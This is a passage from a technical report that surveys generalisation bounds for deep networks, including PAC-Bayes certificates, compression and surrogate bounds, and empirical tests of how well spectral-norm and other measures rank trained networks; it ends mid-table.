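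Across six networks with up to 2.4 million weights, the bounds ranged from 16.1% to 22.3%. For a 600-unit network trained on random labels, the KL divergence rose to 201,131 and the bound was vacuous. Unlike a parameter count, the bound therefore distinguishes a network that learned from one that memorised. The bound does not cover the original network, and Dziugaite and Roy remark that a guarantee for a deterministic network may need additional structure.

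### Learning the prior from part of the data

*Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks* (Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues, 2020) uses training objectives that stay tight when the training error is small. On ten-class MNIST, with a prior centred at the initial weights, a four-layer convolutional network had an error bound of 21.7% and a test error of 5.1%.

The bound fell much further when they learned the prior. They trained a network on part of the training set, centred the prior at its weights, and computed the bound on the remaining examples. The same architecture then had a bound of 1.6% and a test error of 1.0%. On CIFAR-10, a 15-layer network with about 13 million weights had a bound of 16.7% and a test error of 14.8%.

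Learning the prior for the CIFAR-10 network used 70% of the data, which left 15,000 images for the bound. The KL divergence was only 0.0003 per example, and the network at the centre of the prior had a test error of 14.9%. If that network had the same error on the 15,000 unused images, Hoeffding's inequality would give it a bound of 15.9% at 95% confidence. That is lower than the PAC-Bayes certificate, and it applies to a network with fixed weights. With a learned prior, the certificate therefore works much like a held-out test of the prior network.

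In more than 600 training runs on a tenth of MNIST, lower certificates went with lower test errors, so Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues also used the certificates to tune hyperparameters without a validation set. *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor, 2025) shows how to include the certificate directly in the training objective. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had already published the figures above when the 2025 paper described its CIFAR-10 bounds as the first non-vacuous ones for neural networks.

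### Certifying a single draw

Instead of drawing new weights for each prediction, one could draw them once and keep them. Disintegrated PAC-Bayes bounds cover this case, and their proof is short. Write kl(h) for the left side of the inequality above, evaluated for a single network h. For networks drawn from the prior, the average of exp(m·kl(h)) over h and over training sets is at most 2√m. Drawing from the posterior Q instead, and multiplying by P(h)/Q(h) to correct for the change, gives the same average. By Markov's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ over both the training set and the single draw h,

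$$m\cdot\mathrm{kl}(h)\;\le\;\ln\frac{Q(h)}{P(h)}+\ln\frac{2\sqrt m}{\delta}$$

The log ratio replaces the KL divergence, which is its average. For Gaussians with equal variance, the log ratio's standard deviation is √(2·KL), or about 45 when the KL divergence is 1,000.

Viallard, Germain and colleagues (2021) found in *A General Framework for the Practical Disintegration of PAC-Bayesian Bounds* that these fluctuations make the bound hard to optimise. They replace the log ratio with the Rényi divergence, a relative of the KL divergence that does not depend on the draw. In the version they recommend, the right side also grows by ln(8/δ²), about 8, an increase they consider small. But the Rényi divergence is larger than the KL divergence, and in this version it is twice as large for Gaussians of equal variance.

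Suppose the KL divergence is 1,000, m is 50,000 and the drawn network makes no training errors. The bound for the randomised network is 2.0%. The bound for a single draw is 2.3%, even if the log ratio is three standard deviations above its average, and 4.0% if it uses the Rényi divergence. At the same KL divergence, the margin lemma of Neyshabur and colleagues has a penalty of 57 percentage points.

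The guarantee has three restrictions. It covers the noisy network w + u, not w itself, so the bound includes any training errors the noise causes. In Dziugaite and Roy's example, the noise raised the training error from 0.1% to 2.8%. The probability δ also accounts for the random draw of the network, so someone who draws ten networks and keeps the best must divide δ among the ten. The rule that turns data into a posterior must be fixed in advance, whereas the ordinary theorem holds for all posteriors at once.

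Training already involves a random draw, namely the initial weights. Clerico, Farghly and colleagues (2022), in *Generalisation under gradient descent via deterministic PAC-Bayes*, use this to certify the network that training returns, without adding noise. Given the training set, gradient descent maps each starting point to an end point, so the initial distribution P turns into a distribution Q over trained networks. To compute the log ratio, one needs to know how much training compresses the region around its path. For continuous gradient descent from Gaussian weights with variance σ², it is

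$$\ln\frac{Q(w_T)}{P(w_T)}=\frac{|w_T|^2-|w_0|^2}{2\sigma^2}+\int_0^T\mathrm{Tr}\,H(w_t)\,dt$$

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, and its trace adds up the curvature in all directions. A path through sharp regions squeezes many starting points together and raises the bound. Halving the spread in one direction adds ln 2. If this term were as large as Dziugaite and Roy's KL divergence of 5,144, training could halve the spread in about 7,400 of their network's 471,000 directions. Clerico and colleagues also treat stochastic gradient descent and methods with momentum.

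### From the noisy copies to their centre

Other methods keep the randomised guarantee and then transfer it to the fixed network at the centre of the noise.

For networks with one hidden layer, the averaging can be exact. Suppose a hidden unit outputs the sign of u·x, where u is Gaussian with mean w and standard deviation σ in each coordinate. Its average output is

$$\mathbb E_u\big[\mathrm{sign}(u\cdot x)\big]=\mathrm{erf}\Big(\frac{w\cdot x}{\sqrt2\,\sigma|x|}\Big)$$

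where erf is a smooth S-shaped function. If w·x = σ|x|, the unit outputs +1 in 84% of draws and −1 in the rest, which averages to 0.68. A fixed network with erf units is therefore the exact average of random networks with sign units, and nobody needs a perturbation bound for the hidden weights. Biggs and Guedj built a non-vacuous margin bound on this idea in 2022. It does not extend directly to deeper networks, because a second hidden layer would have to act on the average of the first layer's outputs, which differs from averaging the second layer's outputs.

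The 2020 bound of Banerjee and co-workers for deep networks contains the residual term mentioned earlier, which more data cannot reduce. According to Lemire Paquin and colleagues, this term has the form c₀·exp(−min(c₂γ², c₁γ)). If all three constants were 1, the term would be 5% at γ = 3 and 1% at γ = 4.6. The only way to shrink it is to raise γ, which increases the margin loss.

Lemire Paquin and colleagues replace inequalities between margin losses with an identity. The Jensen gap of a loss is the loss of the central network minus the average loss of its noisy copies. The generalisation gap of the central network equals that of the copies plus Ω, the Jensen gap on new data minus the Jensen gap on the training data. Suppose the central network has a loss of 0.10 on the training data and 0.16 on new data, and the copies average 0.13 and 0.18. The Jensen gaps are then −0.03 and −0.02, so Ω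 is 0.01. The copies' generalisation gap is 0.05, and adding Ω gives the central network's gap of 0.06.

A PAC-Bayes theorem bounds the copies' gap, so only Ω remains to be bounded. Lemire Paquin and colleagues show that Ω shrinks as 1/√m for smooth losses and networks, at a rate that depends on the first and second derivatives of the scores with respect to the weights. Sharpness on the training data does not enter as a separate additive term, unlike in the simplest argument for convex losses. Their theorem contains an unspecified absolute constant, so it shows how the derandomisation term scales but cannot give a percentage. It also excludes ReLU networks.

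A majority vote over several classifiers is another deterministic predictor. Earlier, the mirror-image argument of Langford and Shawe-Taylor bounded a fixed classifier's error by twice the randomised error. Leblanc and Germain (2025), in *A Framework for PAC-Bayes Derandomization*, sharpen this factor. Let R(Q) be the error of a classifier drawn at random according to the voting weights. Let a be its average error on examples that the vote gets right, and b its average error on those that the vote gets wrong. Then the error of the vote is

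$$R=\frac{R(Q)-a}{b-a}$$

The vote errs only if classifiers with at least half the total weight are wrong, so b is at least 0.5. Since a is at least 0, the factor of 2 is the worst case. With three classifiers of weight 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, any wrong majority has a weight of at least 0.60, which lowers the factor to 1.67. Leblanc and Germain obtained bounds up to twice as tight as those of popular baselines, though sometimes with a loss of accuracy. The formula holds for any predictor, but useful limits on a and b depend on the structure of the vote. A deep network at the centre of Gaussian noise has no similar guarantee, because most of its noisy copies can be right when it is wrong.

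### Counting bits

A compression bound uses the argument for a countable list of predictors from the start of this report. The list contains every network that a fixed code can describe, and shorter descriptions receive a larger share of δ. The test error of a network with a description of l bits exceeds its training error by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{l\ln2+2\ln l+\ln\frac1\delta}{2m}}$$

With 60,000 examples, a one-kilobyte description of the network adds 21.5 percentage points to the error bound, and the bound becomes vacuous at about 22 kilobytes. Dziugaite and Roy's network of 471,000 weights would take up 1.9 megabytes at 32 bits per weight, so it would need strong compression to get a non-vacuous bound.

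Zhou and co-workers (2019) pruned trained networks. Lotfi and co-workers (2022) restricted training to a random low-dimensional subspace of weight space and rounded the coordinates to a small set of values. *Escaping Parameter Space* (Göring, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists the resulting error bounds for LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, on MNIST as about 46% for pruning and 11.6% for the subspace method, with test errors near 1%. The subspace method gave bounds of 58.2% on CIFAR-10 and 94.6% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

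In 2024, Lotfi and co-workers extended the approach to language models such as GPT-2 and LLaMA 2. Than and Phan (2025) point out in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* that the guarantee covers the compressed and fine-tuned model, which may be much worse than the original. The noise-stability method of Arora and colleagues has the same restriction.

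### A bound for unmodified networks that cannot hold

Than and Phan aim to certify the original network from its training data alone. They divide the input space into 200 regions, chosen independently of the training set, and count the training images in each. Their bound is the training error plus a term that depends on these counts. For 30 networks trained on ImageNet, they based the regions on the validation images. The bounds ranged from 30.0% to 45.7%, and the test errors from 11.8% to 30.1%.

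However, the added term does not depend on the network. With randomly placed regions, it is 36.7 percentage points for all 30 networks. Zhang and colleagues trained an Inception network on randomly labelled ImageNet images, and its training error was 4.8%. Random labels do not change the region counts, so the formula would give that network an error of at most 41.5%, but its true error on new random labels is 99.9%.

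The theorem allows the network to depend on the training data in any way, so it cannot be correct as stated. The mistake seems to be in a step that bounds the error for a fixed model and then averages over models, which is valid only if the model is independent of the sample. The published values are therefore not guarantees for trained networks.

### Comparing the network with a second predictor

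A sound way to certify an unmodified network f is to compare it with a surrogate h, another predictor that has a good bound of its own. Whenever f is wrong, either h is wrong too or the two disagree. Hence

$$L_0(f)\;\le\;L_0(h)+\Pr\big[f(x)\ne h(x)\big]$$

Measuring the disagreement requires unseen inputs but no labels. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, applied this to a ResNet-18 with a test error of 5.8% on CIFAR-10. After removing a validation set, they set aside 20% of the remaining training images to measure disagreement.

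The bound was 28.1% with a PAC-Bayes surrogate and 35.1% with a compressed one. The lowest bound, 17.4%, came from a surrogate network trained on a random subset of the images and tested on the others. On MNIST, the same kind of surrogate gave a bound of 1.8% for a network with a test error of 0.5%.

If the 9,000 CIFAR-10 images set aside have labels, one can test f on them directly. With an observed error of 5.8%, Hoeffding's inequality would give a bound of 7.4% at the 99% confidence that Bazinet and colleagues use. The surrogate method is therefore useful mainly when unlabelled inputs are plentiful and labels are scarce. It can also bound how much the error changes when someone replaces a model with a version that uses fewer resources. For 4-bit versions of the language models DistilBERT and GPT-2, this bound was about 2 percentage points.

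Göring and colleagues use a surrogate built from the network itself. Their decoder classifies an input by a vote among the training examples whose last-layer representations are nearest to its own. They split the training data into five parts and train an additional network without each part. Their bound adds three quantities:

- the decoder's error on the omitted part,
- how often the decoder disagrees with the network trained without that part,
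- how often that network disagrees with the one trained on all the data, measured on separate unlabelled inputs.

For a ResNet-50 with a test error of 4.3% on CIFAR-10, the three terms were 5.7%, 1.8% and 1.2%, which sum to 8.7%. Correcting for statistical uncertainty raises the total to 12.4%. On CIFAR-100, the bound was 44.6% and the test error was 19.4%.

A tight certificate does not need the decoder. The omitted part has labels, so one can measure the additional network's error on it directly. That error is at most the sum of the first two quantities, and it needs one statistical correction instead of two. The decoder is used to show whether a poor bound comes from the representation or from the final layer.

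### Against a held-out test set

| Method | Certified predictor | Data and network | Bound | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised noise (Dziugaite and Roy) | Randomised network | MNIST in two classes, 600 hidden units | 16.1% | 3.4% |
| Learned prior (Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues) | Randomised network | MNIST, 4 layers | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| Learned prior (the same) | Randomised network | CIFAR-10, 15 layers | 16.7% | 14.8% |
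| Compression (Zhou and co-workers) | Compressed network | MNIST, LeNet-5 | 46% | 1% |
| Compression (Lotfi and co-workers) | Compressed network | MNIST, LeNet-5 | 11.6% | 1% |
| PAC-Bayes surrogate (Bazinet and colleagues) | Trained network | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 28.1% | 5.8% |
| Random-subset surrogate (the same) | Trained network | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 17.4% | 5.8% |
| Representation (Göring and colleagues) | Trained network | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 12.4% | 4.3% |
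| 10,000 held-out images (calculated) | Trained network | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 5.5% | 4.3% |

The last row uses Hoeffding's inequality. With 10,000 labelled examples that played no part in training, the test error exceeds the observed error by more than √(ln 20/20,000), about 1.2 percentage points, with probability at most 5%. This holds for a network of any size, however it was trained. Testing 1,000 networks on the same examples and keeping the best raises the margin only to 2.2 points, by the finite-class formula. Exact binomial calculations give tighter bounds when error rates are small. Dziugaite and Roy report that held-out data gave bounds of about 3% in their experiments, compared with at least 16% from PAC-Bayes.

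A held-out test is therefore the natural way to certify a network whenever labelled examples are available, although those examples cannot also be used for training. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues propose self-certified learning, which uses all the data both to train the predictor and to certify it. This could matter when labels are expensive, but their tightest bounds still need examples that the prior has not seen. A single draw from the learned posterior would give a fixed network with little extra penalty. If only unlabelled data are available, a surrogate is the better option.

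A bound can also help explain why a network generalises, whereas a held-out test only measures how well it does. Dziugaite and Roy argue that a bound must be non-vacuous to explain generalisation. Theirs is non-vacuous and uses only the training data and the initial weights. It supports the idea that ordinary training ends in a large region of weights that nearly all classify well. But the bound was 16.1% and the randomised network's test error was 3.4%, so the bound explains only part of the network's performance.

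Compression bounds attribute generalisation to a different cause, that a short description can reproduce most of what the network learned. The trajectory bound of Clerico and colleagues relates generalisation to the curvature along the path of gradient descent. Learned priors give tighter certificates but weaker explanations, because they do not explain why the network at the centre of the prior generalises. Random-subset surrogates have the same weakness.

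Göring and colleagues also tested their explanation by training six-layer networks on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, with a penalty that pushed apart the representations of images in the same class. As the decoder's error rose, test accuracy fell towards 10%, the accuracy of random guessing, while training accuracy stayed near 100%. Destroying the class structure of the representations was thus enough to destroy generalisation. Göring and colleagues leave open why ordinary training creates that structure.

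## Checking a bound against trained networks

The bound in Theorem 1 is too loose to serve as a guarantee. It could still help explain generalisation if it were smaller for networks that generalise better, or if it fell at the right rate as the training set grew. Researchers have tested the spectral-norm bounds for both properties.

The proofs do not settle either question. A valid bound can rank networks incorrectly unless it is nearly tight. For example, if two networks have test errors of 5% and 10%, bounds of 10,000 and 1,000 both hold, but the worse network has the smaller bound.

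### Comparing two rankings

To test how well a bound ranks networks, one trains a set of them, measures each generalisation gap on held-out data and computes each bound. Kendall's τ compares the order of the bounds with the order of the gaps. Each pair of networks scores +1 if the network with the larger bound also has the larger gap, and −1 if it has the smaller one. The average score over all pairs is τ, which is 1 for identical orders, −1 for opposite orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. At τ = 0.5, the bound orders 75% of the pairs correctly.

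A good τ can come from a single easy pattern. Suppose four networks differ in depth and learning rate:

| Depth | Learning rate | Generalisation gap | Complexity measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Low | 20% | 5 |
| 2 | High | 18% | 6 |
| 8 | Low | 12% | 2 |
| 8 | High | 10% | 3 |

The measure orders four of the six pairs correctly, so τ is (4 − 2)/6 ≈ 0.33. Those four pairs all differ in depth, and the measure misorders every pair that differs only in learning rate.

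Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, therefore added a score called Ψ. They compute τ within each group of networks that differ in only one hyperparameter (a setting chosen before training), average over the groups for that hyperparameter, and then average over all hyperparameters. In the example, depth scores 1 and the learning rate −1, so Ψ is 0. In their experiments, a measure that captured depth perfectly and guessed at random otherwise would have τ = 0.362 but Ψ = 0.11.

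### The spectral bound on 2,187 networks

Jiang and colleagues trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with three settings for each of seven hyperparameters: batch size, dropout (the share of units switched off at random during training), learning rate, depth, optimiser, weight decay and width. The combinations give 3⁷ = 2,187 networks. They repeated the experiment five times and also ran it on SVHN.

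Jiang and colleagues stopped training each network once its cross-entropy loss, which gradient descent minimises, reached 0.01. If they had trained for a fixed number of epochs instead, some networks would have fitted the training data more closely than others, and the training loss alone would have predicted the generalisation gap. The networks used batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network during training. The researchers merged this rescaling into the weights before computing any norm, so that the norms described the function that the network computes.

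Their "spectral bound" is the convolutional version of Theorem 1 that Pitas and colleagues derived, with its constants. They compare it to the bound of Bartlett and colleagues, but it contains Frobenius norms instead of (2,1) norms. Apart from a factor that depends only on the architecture and a small logarithmic term, the spectral bound is Λ²R/γ². They measure the weights from zero, and the Frobenius norm counts each filter weight once. For γ they take the 10th percentile of the training margins, which keeps the margin loss at about 10%. A valid bound would need a grid over γ, but the grid would hardly affect a ranking.

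The table gives the scores for three of the hyperparameters and the two overall scores.

| Measure | Depth | Learning rate | Dropout | τ | Ψ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | −0.909 | 0 | 0 | −0.175 | −0.154 |
| Spectral bound, weights measured from zero | −0.908 | −0.665 | −0.762 | −0.537 | −0.434 |
| Spectral bound, measured from initial weights | −0.908 | −0.721 | −0.845 | −0.576 | −0.508 |
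| Λ² alone | −0.909 | −0.722 | −0.724 | −0.559 | −0.482 |
| R alone | −0.898 | 0.744 | 0.351 | −0.008 | 0.243 |
| Path norm | 0.934 | 0.049 | 0.270 | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| PAC-Bayes with measured noise | 0.546 | 0.705 | −0.076 | 0.293 | 0.360 |
| Magnitude-aware sharpness | 0.824 | 0.762 | 0.148 | 0.484 | 0.516 |
| True gap plus random noise | 0.717 | 0.536 | 0.657 | 0.714 | 0.487 |

The last row is for comparison. Jiang and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points to each network's true gap and ranked the networks by the result.

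The spectral bound orders about 23% of the pairs correctly, so reversing its ranking would give a fairly good predictor. Its score is negative for all seven hyperparameters. The averages over five runs are almost the same (−0.535 and −0.438), and on SVHN the scores are −0.616 and −0.329. Leaving out the architecture factor does not change the results.

Depth has the worst score. Deeper networks had smaller gaps in about 95% of the comparisons, while the spectral bound grew with depth in almost all of them, as a parameter count does. Jiang and colleagues replaced Λ² with d·Λ^{2/d}, the sum of the squared spectral norms after rescaling all layers to the same norm. The score for depth went from −0.909 to +0.909. The other six scores did not change, because the new measure orders networks of equal depth exactly as Λ² does, so Ψ rose only to −0.223.

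Dropout and the learning rate also have strongly negative scores, because more dropout and higher learning rates usually reduced the gap but increased the spectral norms. Jiang and colleagues suggest that more randomness in training enlarges the weights. Without Λ, the sum R of the stable ranks has a positive score for learning rate, dropout, batch size, optimiser and weight decay, so the product of spectral norms causes the failure on these settings. Both factors fail for depth.

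The bound still carries information about generalisation. Jiang and colleagues also measured how much knowing which of two networks has the larger value of a measure helps predict which generalises better. The score runs from 0 to 1 and ignores the direction of the relationship. Taking the lowest score after fixing up to two hyperparameters, they found 0.036 for the spectral bound and 0.024 for the path norm. Much of the information came from depth, since fixing the depth alone cut the spectral bound's score from 0.22 to 0.08.

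### Measuring the noise instead of deriving it

The PAC-Bayes measure in the table uses the same Gaussian prior and noise as the proof of Theorem 1, but Jiang and colleagues measure σ on the trained network. They search for the largest σ at which the noisy copies have an average training error of at most 10%, and then compute |w|²/(4σ²) plus a logarithmic term. Measuring σ this way raises Ψ from −0.434 to 0.360, so the wrong ranking comes from the perturbation bound, which derives σ from the spectral norms. However, when σ is measured, the bound covers only the randomised network.

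The weight norm contributes little to this result, because 1/σ² alone has nearly the same scores (0.303 and 0.346). The norm mattered more in the earlier comparisons of true and random labels.

Moving the prior to the initial weights worsened the ranking, lowering Ψ from 0.360 to 0.066. The distance from initialisation alone had a Ψ of −0.341, and its correlation with the generalisation gap was still negative among networks trained without weight decay. So measuring from the initial weights had no advantage in these experiments, although it did in the studies of network width.

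Magnitude-aware sharpness is the best measure in the table. Each weight may move by up to a fraction α′ of its own size, plus 0.001, in whichever direction raises the training error most. The measure is 1/α′² for the largest α′ that keeps the training error at or below 10%. Its Ψ is higher than even that of the noisy copy of the true gap, although its τ is lower.

This number is only one ingredient of a bound, and the full bound built from it does much worse, with a τ of −0.158 and a Ψ of −0.059. The full bound uses the best prior width, which greatly reduced the KL divergence, and so the bound's value, in the worked calculation. But this choice also brings back a term for every weight, which makes the ranking worse. For depth and width, the full bound has exactly the same scores as the parameter count.

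The path norm multiplies the weights along each route from an input to an output, squares each product, and adds up the squares. Unlike Λ, it takes into account how the layers combine. In the earlier pair of matrices, one multiplies the first coordinate by 2 and the second by 0.1, and the other does the reverse. Λ² is 16, but the sum over routes is 2² × 0.1² + 0.1² × 2² = 0.08. If the first matrix is applied twice instead, Λ² and the sum over routes are both about 16.

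A good ranking does not show that a measure explains generalisation. The variance of the gradients at the end of training scored 0.311 and 0.292, close to the path norm's scores, although no bound in the study contains it.

### Bounds that grow with the training set

The second test is to train the same architecture on training sets of increasing size m, stop each run at the same margin, and plot the test error and the bound against m on logarithmic axes. A quantity proportional to m^a appears as a straight line with slope a.

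Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, trained fully connected networks of depth 5 and width 1,024 on MNIST. They used stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 and a batch size of 1, and stopped when 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10. They then computed the bounds of Neyshabur and colleagues and of Bartlett and colleagues at γ = 10, measuring weights from their initial values.

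| Setting | Test error | Bounds | Test error with ten times the data | Bounds with ten times the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 5, batch size 1 | m^−0.43 | m^0.68 | 2.7 times smaller | 4.8 times larger |
| Depth 5, batch size 32 | m^−0.44 | m^−0.23 | 2.8 times smaller | 1.7 times smaller |
| One hidden layer, 50,000 units | m^−0.35 | m^−0.066 | 2.2 times smaller | 1.2 times smaller |

A bound based on the number of parameters falls as m^−0.5 in every setting. It is vacuous for such networks, but it changes with m at roughly the right rate.

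The norms cause the growth in the first row. The product of the spectral norms grew in proportion to m, and the distance from initialisation grew at least as m^0.4. If the five layers contributed equally to the growth of the product, though in fact the first layer contributed most, each spectral norm would grow as m^0.2. The distance divided by the spectral norm would then grow at least as m^0.2, and the bound at least as m^(1 + 0.2 − 0.5) = m^0.7, which is close to the measured exponent.

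Nagarajan and Kolter tested whether a different margin, width or loss would remove the growth with m. Setting γ to the median training margin did not, because the median grew only as m^0.2, and the bounds still grew as m^0.48. This choice also counts half of the training examples as errors. The bounds also grew at widths of 128 and 2,000, as m^0.94 and m^0.79 respectively. With a squared loss, for which the weights do not drift towards infinity, the distance from initialisation still grew as m^0.35 and the product of spectral norms as about m^0.3.

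A better centre for the prior does not help either. They trained two networks from the same initial weights on independent training sets, and the distance between the trained networks also grew with m. So any centre fixed before seeing the data is at least half that distance from one of them. Even when they trained twice on the same examples in a different order, the distance between the two sets of final weights grew as fast as the distance from initialisation.

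But every network on the straight line between two such solutions had the same test error as the two solutions. Gradient descent therefore seems to end at different points in one wide region of equally good weights. The norm-based bounds count the width of this region as complexity.

Batch size has a similar effect when the training set is fixed. With 16,384 examples, the bounds rose by about two orders of magnitude as the batch size fell, while the test error fell slightly. Jiang and colleagues likewise found that noisier training went with larger spectral norms and smaller generalisation gaps. Nagarajan and Kolter take the results at small batch sizes as a sign of a deeper problem with uniform convergence, and they prove a theorem about it in the same paper.

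### True labels against random labels

Bartlett and colleagues had reported more favourable evidence in 2017. They trained an AlexNet on CIFAR-10 using plain stochastic gradient descent without regularisation, once with the true labels and once with random ones. During training, they compared the generalisation gap with Λ, the product of the spectral norms. Both were larger for random labels, and Λ followed the gap closely, whereas the ordinary norm of the weights did not.

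Λ kept growing after the gap had levelled off. The margins grew too, and dividing Λ by the margin removed the growth.

They also compared datasets by dividing each training margin by the complexity term of their bound. Before this step, the margins for true and random labels looked alike. Afterwards, the margins on MNIST were far larger than those on CIFAR-10, which were larger than those for random labels. By this measure, CIFAR-100 was about as hard as CIFAR-10 with random labels, which matches its high test error. Weight decay had no visible effect on the margins.

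These results are compatible with the failures above, because the experiments change different things. Suppose two training images are a distance r apart and have different labels, and the network gives both a margin of at least γ. Its output must then change by at least √2·γ between them, and it can change by at most Λr, so

$$\frac{\Lambda}{\gamma}\;\ge\;\frac{\sqrt2}{r}$$

Two images with different labels require Λ/γ to be at least 1.4 if they are at distance 1, and at least 14 if they are at distance 0.1. Random labels give many similar images different labels, so a network can fit them only if Λ is large relative to its margin.

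Jiang and colleagues compared networks that all fitted the same true labels, so this requirement was the same for all of them. The differences in Λ/γ came from depth, dropout and the learning rate, and were negatively correlated with the gap. A spectral-norm bound can therefore distinguish memorising from learning but give the wrong ranking among networks that have learned. By contrast, a parameter-count bound is the same for true and random labels but falls as the training set grows.

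True and random labels lead to very different generalisation gaps, as in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues. Networks trained on true labels with slightly different settings have much more similar gaps, so ranking them is a harder test of a bound. Jiang and colleagues also regard random labels as an artificial way to produce different gaps, and warn that conclusions from them may not carry over to ordinary training.

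### Worst cases instead of averages

*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) objects to the averaging in Ψ. A measure that gets nine comparisons right and the tenth wrong every time the training is repeated has a good average, but its consistent failure on the tenth refutes it as a general explanation.

Dziugaite et al. (2020) trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN with five learning rates, five depths, five widths and four training set sizes. This gives 1,000 settings across the two datasets, with ten networks trained for each. A comparison consists of two settings that differ in one hyperparameter. Its sign-error is the share of network pairs in which a measure predicts the wrong direction of change in generalisation error, so 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The robust sign-error is the largest sign-error over all comparisons.

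Small differences in test error are often due to chance, so Dziugaite and colleagues filtered them out. With 10,000 test images, their filter keeps only pairs of networks whose measured errors differ by about 2 percentage points or more. Of 4,000 comparisons that varied the width, 328 remained. The networks were all so large that width hardly changed their test error, so a score without the filter would be mostly noise. Jiang and colleagues had not filtered their pairs.

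Each of the 24 measures had at least one comparison in which it was wrong for every pair, which gives a robust sign-error of 1. The results for single hyperparameters are more informative:

- **Training set size.** Most measures predicted the effect correctly. Products of Frobenius norms sometimes grew with the data, mainly in shallow, narrow networks.
- **Depth.** Many measures failed in most comparisons. One PAC-Bayes measure, which scales the noise to each weight, was reliable between depths of 3 and 4 blocks and failed completely between 4 and 5. Almost all of its failures were on CIFAR-10.
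- **Learning rate.** Norm-based measures did better than the others.

The result for training set size looks better than that of Nagarajan and Kolter, but sign-error depends only on the direction of a change. A bound that falls as m^−0.01 would pass, and so would the bounds in the table above at batch size 32, although their exponents are only about half that of the test error.

Spectral measures again did badly on average, while path norms and PAC-Bayes measures of flatness did well. The latter two groups were also among the best when Dziugaite and colleagues fitted a straight line to predict the size of the generalisation gap from a measure, choosing the line with the smallest worst-case error over all 1,000 settings. Many measures beat a constant prediction in this test.

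One bad comparison among hundreds is enough to give a measure a robust sign-error of 1. That score shows that the measure doesn't explain generalisation in every setting tested, but the measure may still be useful within a narrower range. On SVHN alone, some measures were reliable in about 90% of the comparisons.

### Other networks and other margins

The studies by Jiang and by Dziugaite and their colleagues used similar architectures and the same two datasets. Vakanski and Xian (2021), in *Evaluation of Complexity Measures for Deep Learning Generalization in Medical Image Analysis*, tested 25 measures on networks that classify breast tumours in ultrasound images as benign or malignant. They varied only the depth, from 2 to 8 blocks of layers (68,000 to 152 million weights), and trained 20 networks at each depth.

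In their first experiment, they trained networks on 3,574 images without regularisation until the training error reached 1%. Deeper networks again generalised better, but here the spectral measures ranked them correctly. The main term of Theorem 1 had a τ of 0.360 when the weights were measured from zero and 0.462 when they were measured from their initial values.

The second experiment used 562 images, batch normalisation, dropout and early stopping. The main term, measured from zero, now had a τ of 0.229 against the generalisation gap and −0.563 against the test error. The signs differ because the shallow networks underfitted. Networks with 2 blocks had a training accuracy of 65% and a test accuracy of 62%, a gap of 3 points. Networks with 7 blocks had accuracies of 89% and 77%, a gap of 12 points, although their test error was much lower. A ranking by the gap is meaningful only if the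 networks have about the same training error, which is why Jiang and colleagues fixed the training loss.

The sign of the correlation for spectral norms therefore varies between experiments. The networks in the second experiment had batch normalisation and dropout, as did many of those that Jiang and colleagues trained, so these methods may contribute to the reversal. Vakanski and Xian changed the dataset and the stopping rule at the same time, so their experiments cannot isolate the cause. A PAC-Bayes measure of flatness that scales the noise to each weight again gave the most consistent results across their experiments.

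Another line of work uses margins without spectral norms. If a network has margin γ on an input, the input must move by at least γ/(√2·Λ) before the prediction can change. Spectral-norm bounds in effect use this worst-case distance, but one can instead search for the nearest point where the prediction changes. Mouton (2024), in *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*, measured such distances at the input and in hidden layers, and found that in many cases large distances did not go with low test error. A new measure that also accounts for where real data lie was generally the most predictive of the margin-based measures, and it outperformed other complexity measures on a standard benchmark.

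## Whether any bound of this kind can succeed

Norm-based bounds can grow with the training set while the test error falls, and better constants would not fix this. Nagarajan and Kolter measured this growth in a 2019 paper, where they also argue that uniform convergence itself is the cause. They construct learning problems in which gradient descent finds a classifier with almost no test error, and prove that every uniform convergence bound for that classifier is close to 1.

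### The smallest class that still gives a guarantee

A uniform convergence bound becomes tighter if one removes from the class the predictors that training never returns. Nagarajan and Kolter take this to its limit. Choose any collection 𝒮 of training sets that together have probability at least 1 − δ, and let ℋ contain only the predictors that the algorithm returns on those sets. The tightest algorithm-dependent uniform convergence bound is the smallest value that

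$$\sup_{S\in\mathcal S}\;\sup_{h\in\mathcal H}\;\big|L_0(h)-\hat L_S(h)\big|$$

can take over all choices of 𝒮, where $\hat L_S(h)$ is the error of h on the set S. Removing more predictors would leave some of the algorithm's own outputs without a guarantee.

The formula compares every predictor in ℋ with every dataset in 𝒮, including datasets the algorithm did not train it on. Suppose each predictor has its own "bad" dataset, on which it performs very poorly. One may discard a fraction δ of all datasets, but they must be the same datasets for every predictor. If the bad datasets are as probable as ordinary ones, most of them stay in 𝒮.

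### A linear classifier with noisy inputs

In the simplest example, each input has a few signal coordinates and D noise coordinates, where D is much larger than the number m of training examples. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The signal part is 2y·v, where v is a fixed vector of length 1/√m, and the noise coordinates are independent Gaussians with variance 32/D. The noise part has squared length of about 32 and carries no information about the label.

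The classifier predicts the sign of w·x. It starts from zero weights and takes one gradient step on the sum of y·(w·x) over the training set. Afterwards its signal weights are 2m·v, and its noise weights are the sum of the training examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by the example's label.

When D = 1,024m, the signal weights contribute 4 to the margin of every example. The noise weights contribute about 32 on a training example, because the sum includes that example's noise vector. On a new example, their contribution is Gaussian with standard deviation 1.

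| Examples | Signal part | Noise part | Margin | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
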